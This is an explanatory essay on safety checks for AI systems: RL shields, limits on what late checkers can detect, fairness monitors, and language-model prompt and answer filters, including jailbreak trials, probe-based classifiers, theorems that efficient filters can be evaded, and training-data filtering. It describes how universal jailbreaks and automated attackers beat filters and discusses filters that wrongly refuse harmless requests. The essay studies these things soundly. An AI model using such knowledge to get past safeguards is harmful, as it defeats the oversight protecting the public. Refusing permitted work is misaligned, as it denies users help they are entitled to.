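A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as its model allows. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment ever does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won for the agent from then on. This is mathematically reasonable, because nobody can plan for behaviour that the model excludes. But if a pipe bursts and the inflow reaches 5 litres per second, the tank's shield is not required to prevent an overflow, and its calculation includes no provision for doing so.

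When designers don't know the probabilities, they can estimate them from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that samples the environment, learns a model, computes a shield from it and only then trains the agent. This works in a simulator, but Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that in real settings nothing protects the agent while it collects the data. Their shield operates from the start and improves as data arrive, though it requires advance knowledge of which states can follow which.

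Early on, such a shield has only rough estimates. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% estimate and blocks the action, so the agent can't gather the data that might have shown the true risk to be 12%. An optimistic shield uses the 10% estimate and allows the action, so the agent gathers the data, but at a risk that may exceed the limit. The convergence result for fixed shields also doesn't cover a shield that changes during training, so the agent may be learning to suit restrictions that no longer exist.

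The shield also needs accurate information about the system's state. In the library by Pranger and Könighofer, the user writes a function that converts the agent's observations into a state of the model, and the shield looks up the allowed actions for that state. If a pedestrian is misclassified as a shadow, the shield returns the actions allowed on an empty road. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe system also needs a verified perception module, a requirement that is hard to meet when a neural network interprets the images.

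If the designers know how far off a sensor can be, they can build the error into the shield. Suppose the tank's gauge is accurate to within 3 litres. A reading of 91 could mean 94, so the shield must now refuse to open the valve at any reading above 90. In general, the shield should allow an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. With no gauge at all, soon no action meets that condition. A tank that starts at 50 litres might overflow after 25 seconds with the valve open, or run dry after 50 seconds with it closed, so no schedule is provably safe for longer than 75 seconds in total.

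Carr and colleagues have built shields for agents that observe only part of their environment. Finding the best policy for such agents is hard and sometimes provably impossible, but a cautious shield may not require finding it. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, their method guarantees safety on non-trivial examples and may speed up learning. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the approach to several agents, each with its own partial view. In its tests, the better of two shields prevented all collisions without restricting the agents much.

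### The reward stays the same

A pre-shield acts earlier than a post-shield because it limits the agent's options before the agent chooses. But neither kind changes what the agent is trying to maximise, which the designers set even earlier when they wrote the reward. Suppose the reward favours low heating costs and a nearly empty tank costs the least to heat. The agent will learn to keep the level at a few litres, and the shield will allow this because no rule requires enough hot water for a bath. Krasowski and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which a shield is so cautious that a car's only safe option is to stand at the side of the road forever.

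Masking also leaves the agent with no evidence about what the blocked actions would do, such as opening the valve at 95 litres. If someone removes the mask after training, perhaps because the agent has such a good safety record, the agent's behaviour in situations where the mask used to block actions is untested. A post-shield that punishes unsafe proposals gives the agent a reason to avoid them, but only the ones the specification forbids.

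## Which harms leave no trace in what a late checker sees?

The water tank's shield had to rely on a gauge that could be wrong by a few litres. Every late check has a similar problem, because it receives only a record of the situation.

### Identical records

Let x be the full situation, including everything that happened in the earlier stages, and let z be the record that reaches the checker. The earlier stages turn x into z and usually discard much of the information. The checker sees only z, so its decision can depend only on z. If a harmful situation and a harmless one produce the same z, every rule treats them alike. Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because the checker would still refuse both with the same probability.

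Suppose 50 proposals arrive with identical records and one of them is harmful. The checker can pass all 50 and let the harm happen, or refuse all 50 and lose 49 sound proposals. If it refuses each one with probability one half, it prevents the harm half the time and loses 24.5 sound proposals on average. Whatever probability it uses, it loses an average of 49 sound proposals for each harm it prevents, so refusing makes sense only if the harm is more than 49 times as bad as wrongly refusing a sound proposal.

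A late check can bind on a harm it cannot detect if it refuses everything that looks the same as the harmful case. For example, a security desk that can't tell liquid explosives from shampoo can ban all large bottles. This works when the harm is severe and the refusals do little damage. Few organisations would accept this approach if only one record in a million were harmful, or if a refusal meant that a patient went untreated.

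### Records that overlap

More often, harmful and harmless situations produce records that overlap without being identical. Statisticians measure the difference with the total variation distance. For any set of records, compare the probability that a harmful situation produces a record in that set with the probability that a harmless one does. The largest gap over all possible sets is the total variation distance, or TV. The records that a checker refuses are one such set, so

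P(refuse | harmful) − P(refuse | harmless) ≤ TV.

The left side measures how well the checker can tell the two apart. It is zero for a checker that either refuses everything or passes everything.

The same limit applies to the checker's error rate. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that if the two kinds of situation are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible average error is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of records they produce. A better algorithm cannot lower this minimum, because it comes from overlap in the evidence itself. The error can be zero only if no record could come from both kinds of situation.

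For example, suppose a food inspector decides whether to release batches on the basis of a laboratory test with these results:

| Test result | Contaminated batches | Sound batches |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | 10% |
| Inconclusive | 30% | 30% |
| Negative | 20% | 60% |

The distance is 0.4. An inspector who refuses only the positive batches stops 50% of the contaminated ones and 10% of the sound ones, a gap of 0.4. If the inspector also refuses the inconclusive batches, those figures rise to 80% and 40%, and the gap stays the same. If half of all batches are contaminated, the inspector is wrong about 30% of them on average under either rule, and no other rule does better.

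Now suppose a clerk truthfully tells the inspector only whether the test was conclusive. It was conclusive for 70% of the batches in both columns, so the distance falls to zero and the inspector can do no better than a coin toss.

Processing a record can never increase the distance. This is the data processing inequality, which *The matrix-vector complexity of $Ax=b$* (2026) includes in a short review. A risk score, a summary or a second opinion based on the same record therefore adds no evidence. It may still help a checker that is short of time or skill, because the bound describes the best possible checker, and real ones, including language-model filters with limited computing power, often do worse.

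### Options that nobody proposed

The record of a proposal usually omits the options that earlier stages failed to generate. Suppose software recommends an operation, and a surgeon checks that it is safe for the patient and approves it. If physiotherapy would have worked just as well, the patient has had an unnecessary operation. The file looks the same as it would for a patient who had no alternative.

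An experienced reviewer might think of the missing option without help. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues report nine experiments on which options come to mind, with 3,972 participants after exclusions. In the first, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and needed to avoid food that was moist, seedy or hard to chew. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish they had considered.

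Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for how much the person liked them in general, but only 49% for how well they suited the situation. Of the dishes people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. People therefore chose sensibly among the dishes they thought of, but which dishes they thought of depended heavily on what they usually liked. The experiment can't show how often somebody overlooked a better dinner, because nobody knows all the dishes a person might have thought of.

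Later experiments used the twelve months of the year, so the full set of options was known. Participants first learned a point value for each month. The researchers then told them that the points no longer mattered and asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (May is the best answer). Months with more points still came to mind more often. The effect was small. In the first of these experiments, each extra point raised the odds by about 3%. In a later one, the effect was not detectable when the months carried losses instead of gains.

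The habit was much stronger with food. Morris and colleagues found that people asked which meal they would least want thought of liked dishes over six times as often as people asked which meal they would most want thought of disliked ones. All of these findings rely on people's memory of what they had considered.

Considering only a few options that have worked before is usually efficient. In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, Morris and colleagues found that it was best to consider only 2 to 12 of them, chosen by past success, unless past success predicted present value perfectly. But this approach works worst in unusual circumstances, which is also when a safety reviewer most needs to think of something new. A reviewer looking for a better option will probably think of what has worked before.

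Software that narrows options can have a similar bias. Large recommender systems often use a fast model to pick a small set of candidates from a huge catalogue, then a slower, more accurate model to choose among them. Wang and Joachims (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* that the fast model may select too few relevant products from small businesses, and the second model can then do little to treat those businesses fairly.

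One study tested remedies on Microsoft search data with 30,000 queries. On average, each query had about 14 relevant pages that nobody had clicked on and about 6 that had clicks. A first stage that favoured popular pages could therefore discard most of the relevant pages, and the second stage would have no sign of the loss.

Wang and Joachims set a target number of relevant items for each group. The first stage keeps the top-scored items from each group until a cautious statistical estimate of how many are relevant reaches the target. In simulations with varying amounts of data and varying model accuracy, only the two versions of this rule consistently kept enough relevant items from both groups. When the fast model was less accurate for one group, the rule kept more items from it, leaving the second stage more items to process. The guarantee covers the average over many queries, so a particular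 search may still lack good candidates. The rule also requires the designers to know which groups to protect.

### Data without an origin or a date

A map may show a road as dry because somebody inspected it an hour ago or because nobody has updated the map since the storm. If the record contains only the word "dry", a flood check must treat both cases alike. The stakes are higher in military targeting, where a building's use may have changed since an analyst last examined it.

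A finished text may also lack any reliable trace of who or what wrote it. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-generated. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, and the average fell to 12%. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use it, so ChatGPT's edits made the essays look more human.

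These detectors are now old. Another team built detectors for the essays in one standardised exam and reported near-perfect results, with no disadvantage for non-native speakers. How much human and AI writing overlap depends on which people and which AI systems might have written the text, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another. Keeping a record of how the student wrote the essay would be easier than inferring it from the finished text.

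### Criteria fixed at the start

Framing influences what later stages measure and therefore what the record contains. If an ambulance service sets out to minimise its average response time, the report on a new plan will probably state that average. A plan that leaves one village waiting an hour can have the same average as a plan that doesn't.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) discusses a similar problem in hiring. A company first decides whom to interview and then whom to hire. It may choose whom to interview by their résumés, although some people who could do the job have weak résumés because nobody showed them how to write one.

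Suppose two groups each include 100 people who could do the job. The company interviews everyone with a good résumé and hires every capable person it meets:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Good résumé, so interviewed | 80 | 40 |
| Hired | 80 | 40 |

An auditor of the interview stage would find that it treated good résumés alike, and an auditor of the hiring stage would find that every capable interviewee got a job. Yet capable people in group B are half as likely to be hired as capable people in group A. The hiring stage could equalise the numbers by turning away 40 capable people from group A, but that would help nobody in group B. However fair it is, the hiring stage can't hire the 60 capable people from group B whom the first stage removed.

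On average, a later stage can sometimes offset an earlier bias. Bower and colleagues show that if both stages judge people by their ability to do the job, a group's overall advantage is the product of its advantages at each stage. In their example, 100 equally qualified people, 10 of them from a minority, apply for 2 jobs, and 20 are interviewed. If the interview stage favours the majority by three to one, the expected number of minority interviewees falls from 2 to 0.71. If the hiring stage then favours the minority by three to one, the expected number of minority hires returns to 0.2, or 10% of the jobs, which matches the minority's share of applicants.

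However, with an average of 0.71 minority interviewees per hiring round, there is often nobody to favour. If each of the ten minority applicants has the same independent chance of an interview, none of them gets one in about 48% of rounds. The correction also requires the hiring manager to know how biased the first stage was, and the interviewees' files don't contain that information.

### Harm that no single decision contains

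Some harms exist only across many decisions. A bank that refuses equally good applicants more often in one district than in another has probably done something wrong, but an official who checks each refusal separately could find all of them defensible.

Schneider's theorem on monitors that halt programs excluded rules of this type because such a monitor must judge each run on its own. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides a theory of these rules. An ordinary rule, or trace property, is a set of allowed runs, and a system obeys it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, where each system is represented by the set of all runs it can produce.

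Some rules can't be checked from the log of a single run. One example is a rule that the mean response time over all runs must be at most one second. Whether a five-second delay is acceptable then depends on how fast the other runs are. Another example is noninterference, a rule for systems that hold secrets. What users with low security clearance observe must be the same as if users with high clearance had issued no commands. To test a run against this rule, one has to compare it with another run in which those commands are missing.

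Refusals never break a safety property, but they can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the program is restricted to always output the secret bit, each output was already allowed, but the program now reveals the secret. Similarly, if a bank approves loans at equal rates in two districts, a final fraud check that refuses some applications from only one district can make the rates unequal, even if each refusal seems reasonable.

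A checker that looks at many decisions together can often detect such a pattern. Suppose a lender should approve 60% of a group's applicants but may be approving only 50%, and both cases are equally likely beforehand. For a single decision, the total variation distance between the two cases is 0.1, so the best guess is wrong 45% of the time. With 100 decisions the error falls to about 16%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows more generally that, for independent samples from the same source, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, unless the two possible sources are identical.

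Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool that monitors the fairness of lending, hiring and similar systems while they run. Its rules can refer to conditional probabilities, such as the approval rate among applicants from a particular group. A monitor like this can alert the lender to a bias, but if it needs several hundred decisions to detect the bias, the alert comes too late for the first few hundred applicants.

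A monitor of one organisation can also miss a harm that several organisations produce together. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) analyses two advertisers that compete for one space on a web page. Suppose an employer bids to show a job advertisement to each of two equally qualified people with 80% probability. A seller of household goods bids independently, with 70% probability for the first person and 10% for the second, and outbids the employer whenever both bid. The first person then sees the job advertisement 24% of the time (0.3 × 0.8), and the second 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Each advertiser may still be fair by its own standards, since the two people may differ in how likely they are to buy household goods.

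If the employer notices that few women see the advertisement, it may bid more for women in general. Dwork and Ilvento show how this can equalise the numbers of men and women who see it while mothers remain excluded, because the seller of household goods still outbids the employer for them. The employer probably can't see this in its own data, and in some places it may be illegal for an employer to collect information on who has children.

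They conclude that testing each component separately cannot show whether the whole system is fair. Their remedy is for the platform to pick at random, before anyone bids, which advertiser may use each space. That advertiser then applies its own rule. If each advertiser gets half of the spaces, both people see the job advertisement 40% of the time. The drawback is that some spaces remain empty, so fewer advertisements appear.

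### What a better-informed checker could see

Most of the harms above are invisible only because the checker received too little information. The laboratory had the test result, the map company knew when it had last updated the road, and the first-stage model had a list of the pages it discarded. A checker with access to those records could distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones at least some of the time. When an option is missing, the checker also needs the power to ask for the discarded option or to send the problem back.

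Sometimes the evidence exists but no stage has collected it. The company in the hiring example has no information about the abilities of people it never interviewed, so forwarding every file to the hiring manager would not help. Someone would have to give a work test to a sample of rejected applicants. Schnell makes a related point about Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a machine and a person to tell which is which. The interrogator can base each question on the last answer, whereas a detector has only the finished essay. A teacher who asks the student to explain a paragraph gets new evidence, so the old limit on accuracy no longer applies. Whether collecting extra evidence is worth the effort, compared with setting an early limit, is a separate question.

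For some hyperproperties, no number of logs would let a monitor reach a verdict. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) discuss a secrecy rule under which every run must look to the public like some run that began in a non-secret state. If a run has no such match so far, a monitor can't report a violation, because a later run might match it. It can't confirm that the system obeys the rule either, because a later run might have no match.

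Chalupa and colleagues solve half of this problem by giving the monitor a model that covers every run that could begin in a non-secret state. If a run has no match even in the model, the monitor can report a violation with certainty, but it still can't certify that the system will always obey the rule. The model gives the monitor knowledge it lacked about how the system works, which the system's designers may well have.

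No checker can tell a harmful decision from a safe one if nothing distinguishes them when the decision is made. Suppose two identical cars leave on the same safe route, and a tree falls on one of them an hour later. A checker may have data showing that trees fall on that road once in 10,000 trips, and it can refuse the route if that risk is too high. But neither a checker nor an early limit can refuse only the trip that will end badly. Either can close the road in high winds, but that also blocks many trips that would have been safe.

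## What can filters on a language model's prompts and answers catch?

A filter on a language model is a late check that reads the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and decides whether the exchange may continue. In tests, good filters stop most attempts to extract dangerous instructions, and on real traffic the newest ones block about one request in 2,000. But the text often doesn't show who is asking or why, and some harmful text may be too hard for any fast filter to recognise.

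The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has a commercial interest in good results, but it has also published several of its filters' failures.

### From a written policy to a refusal

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter based on a written policy, called a constitution, that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. A policy on chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. The permitted list keeps the filter from refusing too many harmless requests on the same topic.

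A language model without safety training then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and a model adds imitations of known attacks. The training set also includes harmless text from contractors. The classifier learns from the examples and doesn't consult the policy when it runs, so it enforces the policy only approximately and can misjudge even cases that the policy clearly settles.

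The prompt filter checks the user's request before the model answers. The answer filter runs while the model writes, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users read the text as it appears, so the filter can't take back anything already on the screen. In one test, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer, which made it look as if a participant had broken the system completely.

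The simplest way to handle a flagged request is to refuse it and show nothing more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a milder fallback. When Claude Fable 5's biology filter flags a request, Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers instead. A student can then still get help, though the weaker model is less useful to an attacker. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

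Switching to an older model can lower performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to an older model, Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

### When the request doesn't show who is asking

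A policy can be clear and still depend on facts that aren't in the text being filtered. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses ("dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders). A penetration test, in which a company hires someone to break into its network, is a high-risk dual use. The tester and a criminal may send the same request. They differ in who they are and whether they have permission, and anyone can type a false claim about either.

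Anthropic handles this instance of the identical-records problem partly by refusing the whole category to the general public. It also offers vetted professionals versions with looser safeguards. The vetting provides evidence that no filter could get from the request.

A filter can also use a clue that correlates with the missing fact. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, that model's filters let users search for security flaws in source code, the code programmers write, but block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Defenders usually have their own source code, which attackers often lack. The clue is imperfect because, as the company acknowledges, some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

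### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier gives each request a score, and the designers choose the score above which the system refuses:

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 | 14% |
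| Medium | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

At every setting, most refusals are mistakes, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. This is true even at the high threshold, where the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in 2,000.

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops 15 more harmful requests and adds 4,500 wrongful refusals, or 300 for each harm prevented. Lowering it from medium to low adds about 11,000 wrongful refusals for each further harm prevented. Three hundred wrongful refusals may be justified to keep weapon instructions from one attacker, but not to block one rude joke. A milder fallback makes a lower threshold more acceptable, since a wrongly flagged user loses less.

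Sharma and colleagues first set limits on mistakes, then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit was that wrongful refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it chose a much stricter setting that blocked almost all biology queries. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A more accurate classifier can reduce wrongful refusals without missing more harm, which changing the threshold can't do. But Anthropic also moved the boundary to allow more requests. It said the new version still generally caught harmful content but gave no miss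 rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from a more accurate classifier.

### How much the 2025 filters stopped

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype and then an improved version. They invited people to find jailbreaks for the prototype, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which use one strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. An amateur who wanted to build a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful.

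Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. But the prototype filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that strict would be hard to put into general use, so the result is weak evidence that a practical filter would work as well.

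The improved version covered chemical weapons only. The team tested it with automatically generated attacks, keeping only those that worked on a model without safety training. The guarded model's own training, an early limit, stopped 14% of these attacks. Adding the filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Hardly any ordinary users send such prompts, so even without the filters they would get harmful answers far less than 86% of the time.

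The filters had moderate drawbacks. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is few enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it probably affected students and chemists most. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

A smaller comparison added the two filters one at a time. On a sample of prompts from the human test, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 14% of the time. Adding the prompt filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well removed three quarters of the remaining harmful answers, bringing the rate to 0.5%.

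Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a public trial that went less well. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions on chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but by the end of the week four people had all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although in practice it could update them.

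### Why the successor reads the whole exchange

The 2025 system judged prompts and answers separately. If someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, a prompt filter should pass the question because it is sensible. The answer "Yes, go ahead" also looks harmless by itself, since it could be about mixing two paints. As a reply to this question, though, it could get somebody poisoned, because the mixture gives off toxic gas.

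A filter that reads only answers can't distinguish a harmful exchange from a harmless one if both contain the same answer. Adding a separate prompt filter doesn't solve the problem, because a prompt and an answer can each be harmless alone but harmful together. To catch these pairs, the same filter has to read both the prompt and the answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this gap. The researchers replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then judges the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. They needed no special training method, because their standard prompt classifier already worked well for this.

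They then looked for ways to make the system cheaper, and had people try to break each version:

| System | Computing cost, relative to separate filters | Serious breaches found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
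| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious breach was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The exchange classifier more than halved the rate of such breaches per attempt. Part of the gain may have come from the exchange classifier being larger than the old answer filter.

The counts are also small. If the final system had been no better than the separate filters, testers would have found about 3.7 serious breaches on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The final system is probably harder to break than the separate filters, but the data can't show that it is harder to break than the exchange classifier. Expert testers outside the main trial found universal jailbreaks for the system with a small and a large classifier, using automated tools and considerable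 effort.

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. This makes the new design look better than it is, because the team's rebuilt version of the separate filters had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the final system reduced refusals by about a third. It refused slightly more than the two exchange-classifier versions.

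### A cheap screen and a second opinion

The final system needs little compute because it uses a probe, a very simple classifier that takes the protected model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model produces internally as it reads and writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines a basic linear probe as one that takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the results over the whole text. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

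Averaging a probe's scores over the whole text could dilute the signal from a short harmful passage in a long harmless answer, and the average isn't available until the answer ends. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged over 16 tokens at a time during training, so that a consistently suspicious passage would trigger the probe but one odd word would not.

Two answers can share a harmless opening even if only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The training labels describe complete answers, so ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. The team gave almost no weight to tokens that the probe rated as harmless, so the opening could keep a low score. Training still heavily penalised a confident alarm in a harmless answer, because in real use a single alarm can end the answer.

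In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the larger classifier ends in a refusal, so the probe can be oversensitive without bothering many users. But if the probe fails to flag a harmful exchange, the larger classifier never checks it.

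Combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two external classifiers. The probe and the external classifier gave less similar scores than the two external classifiers did, so one could more often catch what the other missed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the full system would add about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

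### Later results from 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was using the same two-stage design for cybersecurity. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the filters caught every harmful example in the company's own coverage test. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like that model on cybersecurity tasks. The filters and fallback keep the public from using most of the new model's extra cybersecurity ability.

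Two outside testing companies found few gaps. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to request 100 harmful and 100 dual-use pieces of information, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use requests and none of the harmful ones.

Harm can also be spread over several exchanges that each look harmless. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that stopping coordinated misuse takes more than blocking individual outputs. It plans an automated system to investigate patterns across many users and conversations. Like a fairness monitor for loans, such a system would often flag the misuse only after the model had given some of the answers.

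The same document casts doubt on human testing as a measure of a filter's strength. The company built an automated attacker and compared it with people who had tried to break three generations of its biological-weapons filters for rewards. On eight questions for each generation, the software matched the best human result once and beat it 23 times. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had lasted weeks or months. Thousands of hours of human testing without a universal jailbreak are therefore weaker evidence that a filter will stop an attacker with good software than that it will stop a person working by hand.

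A filter also has to be switched on to catch anything, however strong its classifier is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons filters didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside workers chatted with its models to help improve them. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, had staff read the suspicious ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

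### What the impossibility theorem proves

No test can show that a filter will stop every future attack. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter can stop every attack.

Their main theorem is about prompt filters. Take any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. Then there is a language model, and a source of adversarial prompts that can make this model produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. For every such filter,

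P(refuse | adversarial) − P(refuse | innocent) ≈ 0.

A filter that passes 99% of the innocent prompts will therefore also pass about 99% of the adversarial ones.

The limit from total variation distance has the same form, but it came from missing evidence. Here, the evidence is in the prompt, and a filter with enough time could find it. The theorem limits what a filter can work out with much less compute than the model uses.

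The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but can't be solved without a set amount of computing time. Cryptographers have proposed some based on a calculation whose steps seem to need to be done one after another, so extra computers would not help, but they have not proved that no shortcut exists.

The condition that the filter be weaker than the model is important. Ball and colleagues consider it realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and someone would have to make sure that it was safe too. They ask why anyone who had such a filter would still use the untrusted model. One possible reply is that judging an answer is a different job from writing one. Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers in their prototype from the same model that the classifiers guarded, and in their later experiments larger classifiers caught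 more attacks. A strong filter is therefore possible, though it can be expensive.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the filter may be more powerful than the model, as long as it runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length). These versions rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

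For answer filters, the theorem is that for any language model there is another model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It also holds when the filter reads both the prompt and the answer, the approach that helped Cunningham and colleagues so much.

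Ball and colleagues choose the standard of harm as part of their proof. They point out that a good filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. Their theorem matters more for harms that are hard to judge, such as a long business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. They also show that letting a filter rewrite prompts instead of only refusing them doesn't always help, if certain methods of watermarking text are secure.

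These theorems prove that models with this weakness exist, but not that a particular commercial model has it or how often a filter will fail in ordinary use. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, an attacker on the cryptocurrency system Ethereum stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed merely theoretical. Their results are a good reason to distrust any claim that a filter works for every possible model. They are much weaker evidence against a filter that stops 95% of the attacks people actually try, because such a filter can still fail on the prompts in the proof.

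Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come only from filters that are outside the model and have no access to its internal workings. The probe in the 2026 system has some access, so the theorems don't directly cover it. They also don't show that such access is enough, so it remains an open question whether a probe could succeed where an outside filter must fail.

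## What changes when a language model's options are limited earlier?

An answer filter leaves the model unchanged, so any dangerous knowledge is still there if the filter fails or is removed. Developers can also act earlier by limiting the text a model learns from, the answers that training rewards, the words it may choose as it writes, or the plan it follows as an agent. The evidence is best for removing knowledge and for fixing an agent's plan in advance. But a prompt can reintroduce removed knowledge, and an agent with a fixed plan can still act on false information.

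### Removing knowledge from the training data

Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it without a filter. Companies usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little fine-tuning (further training) can undo this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict version removed every such document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training, where it removed 5% of documents instead of the strict version's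 9%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

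The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models protected only by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those other methods but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

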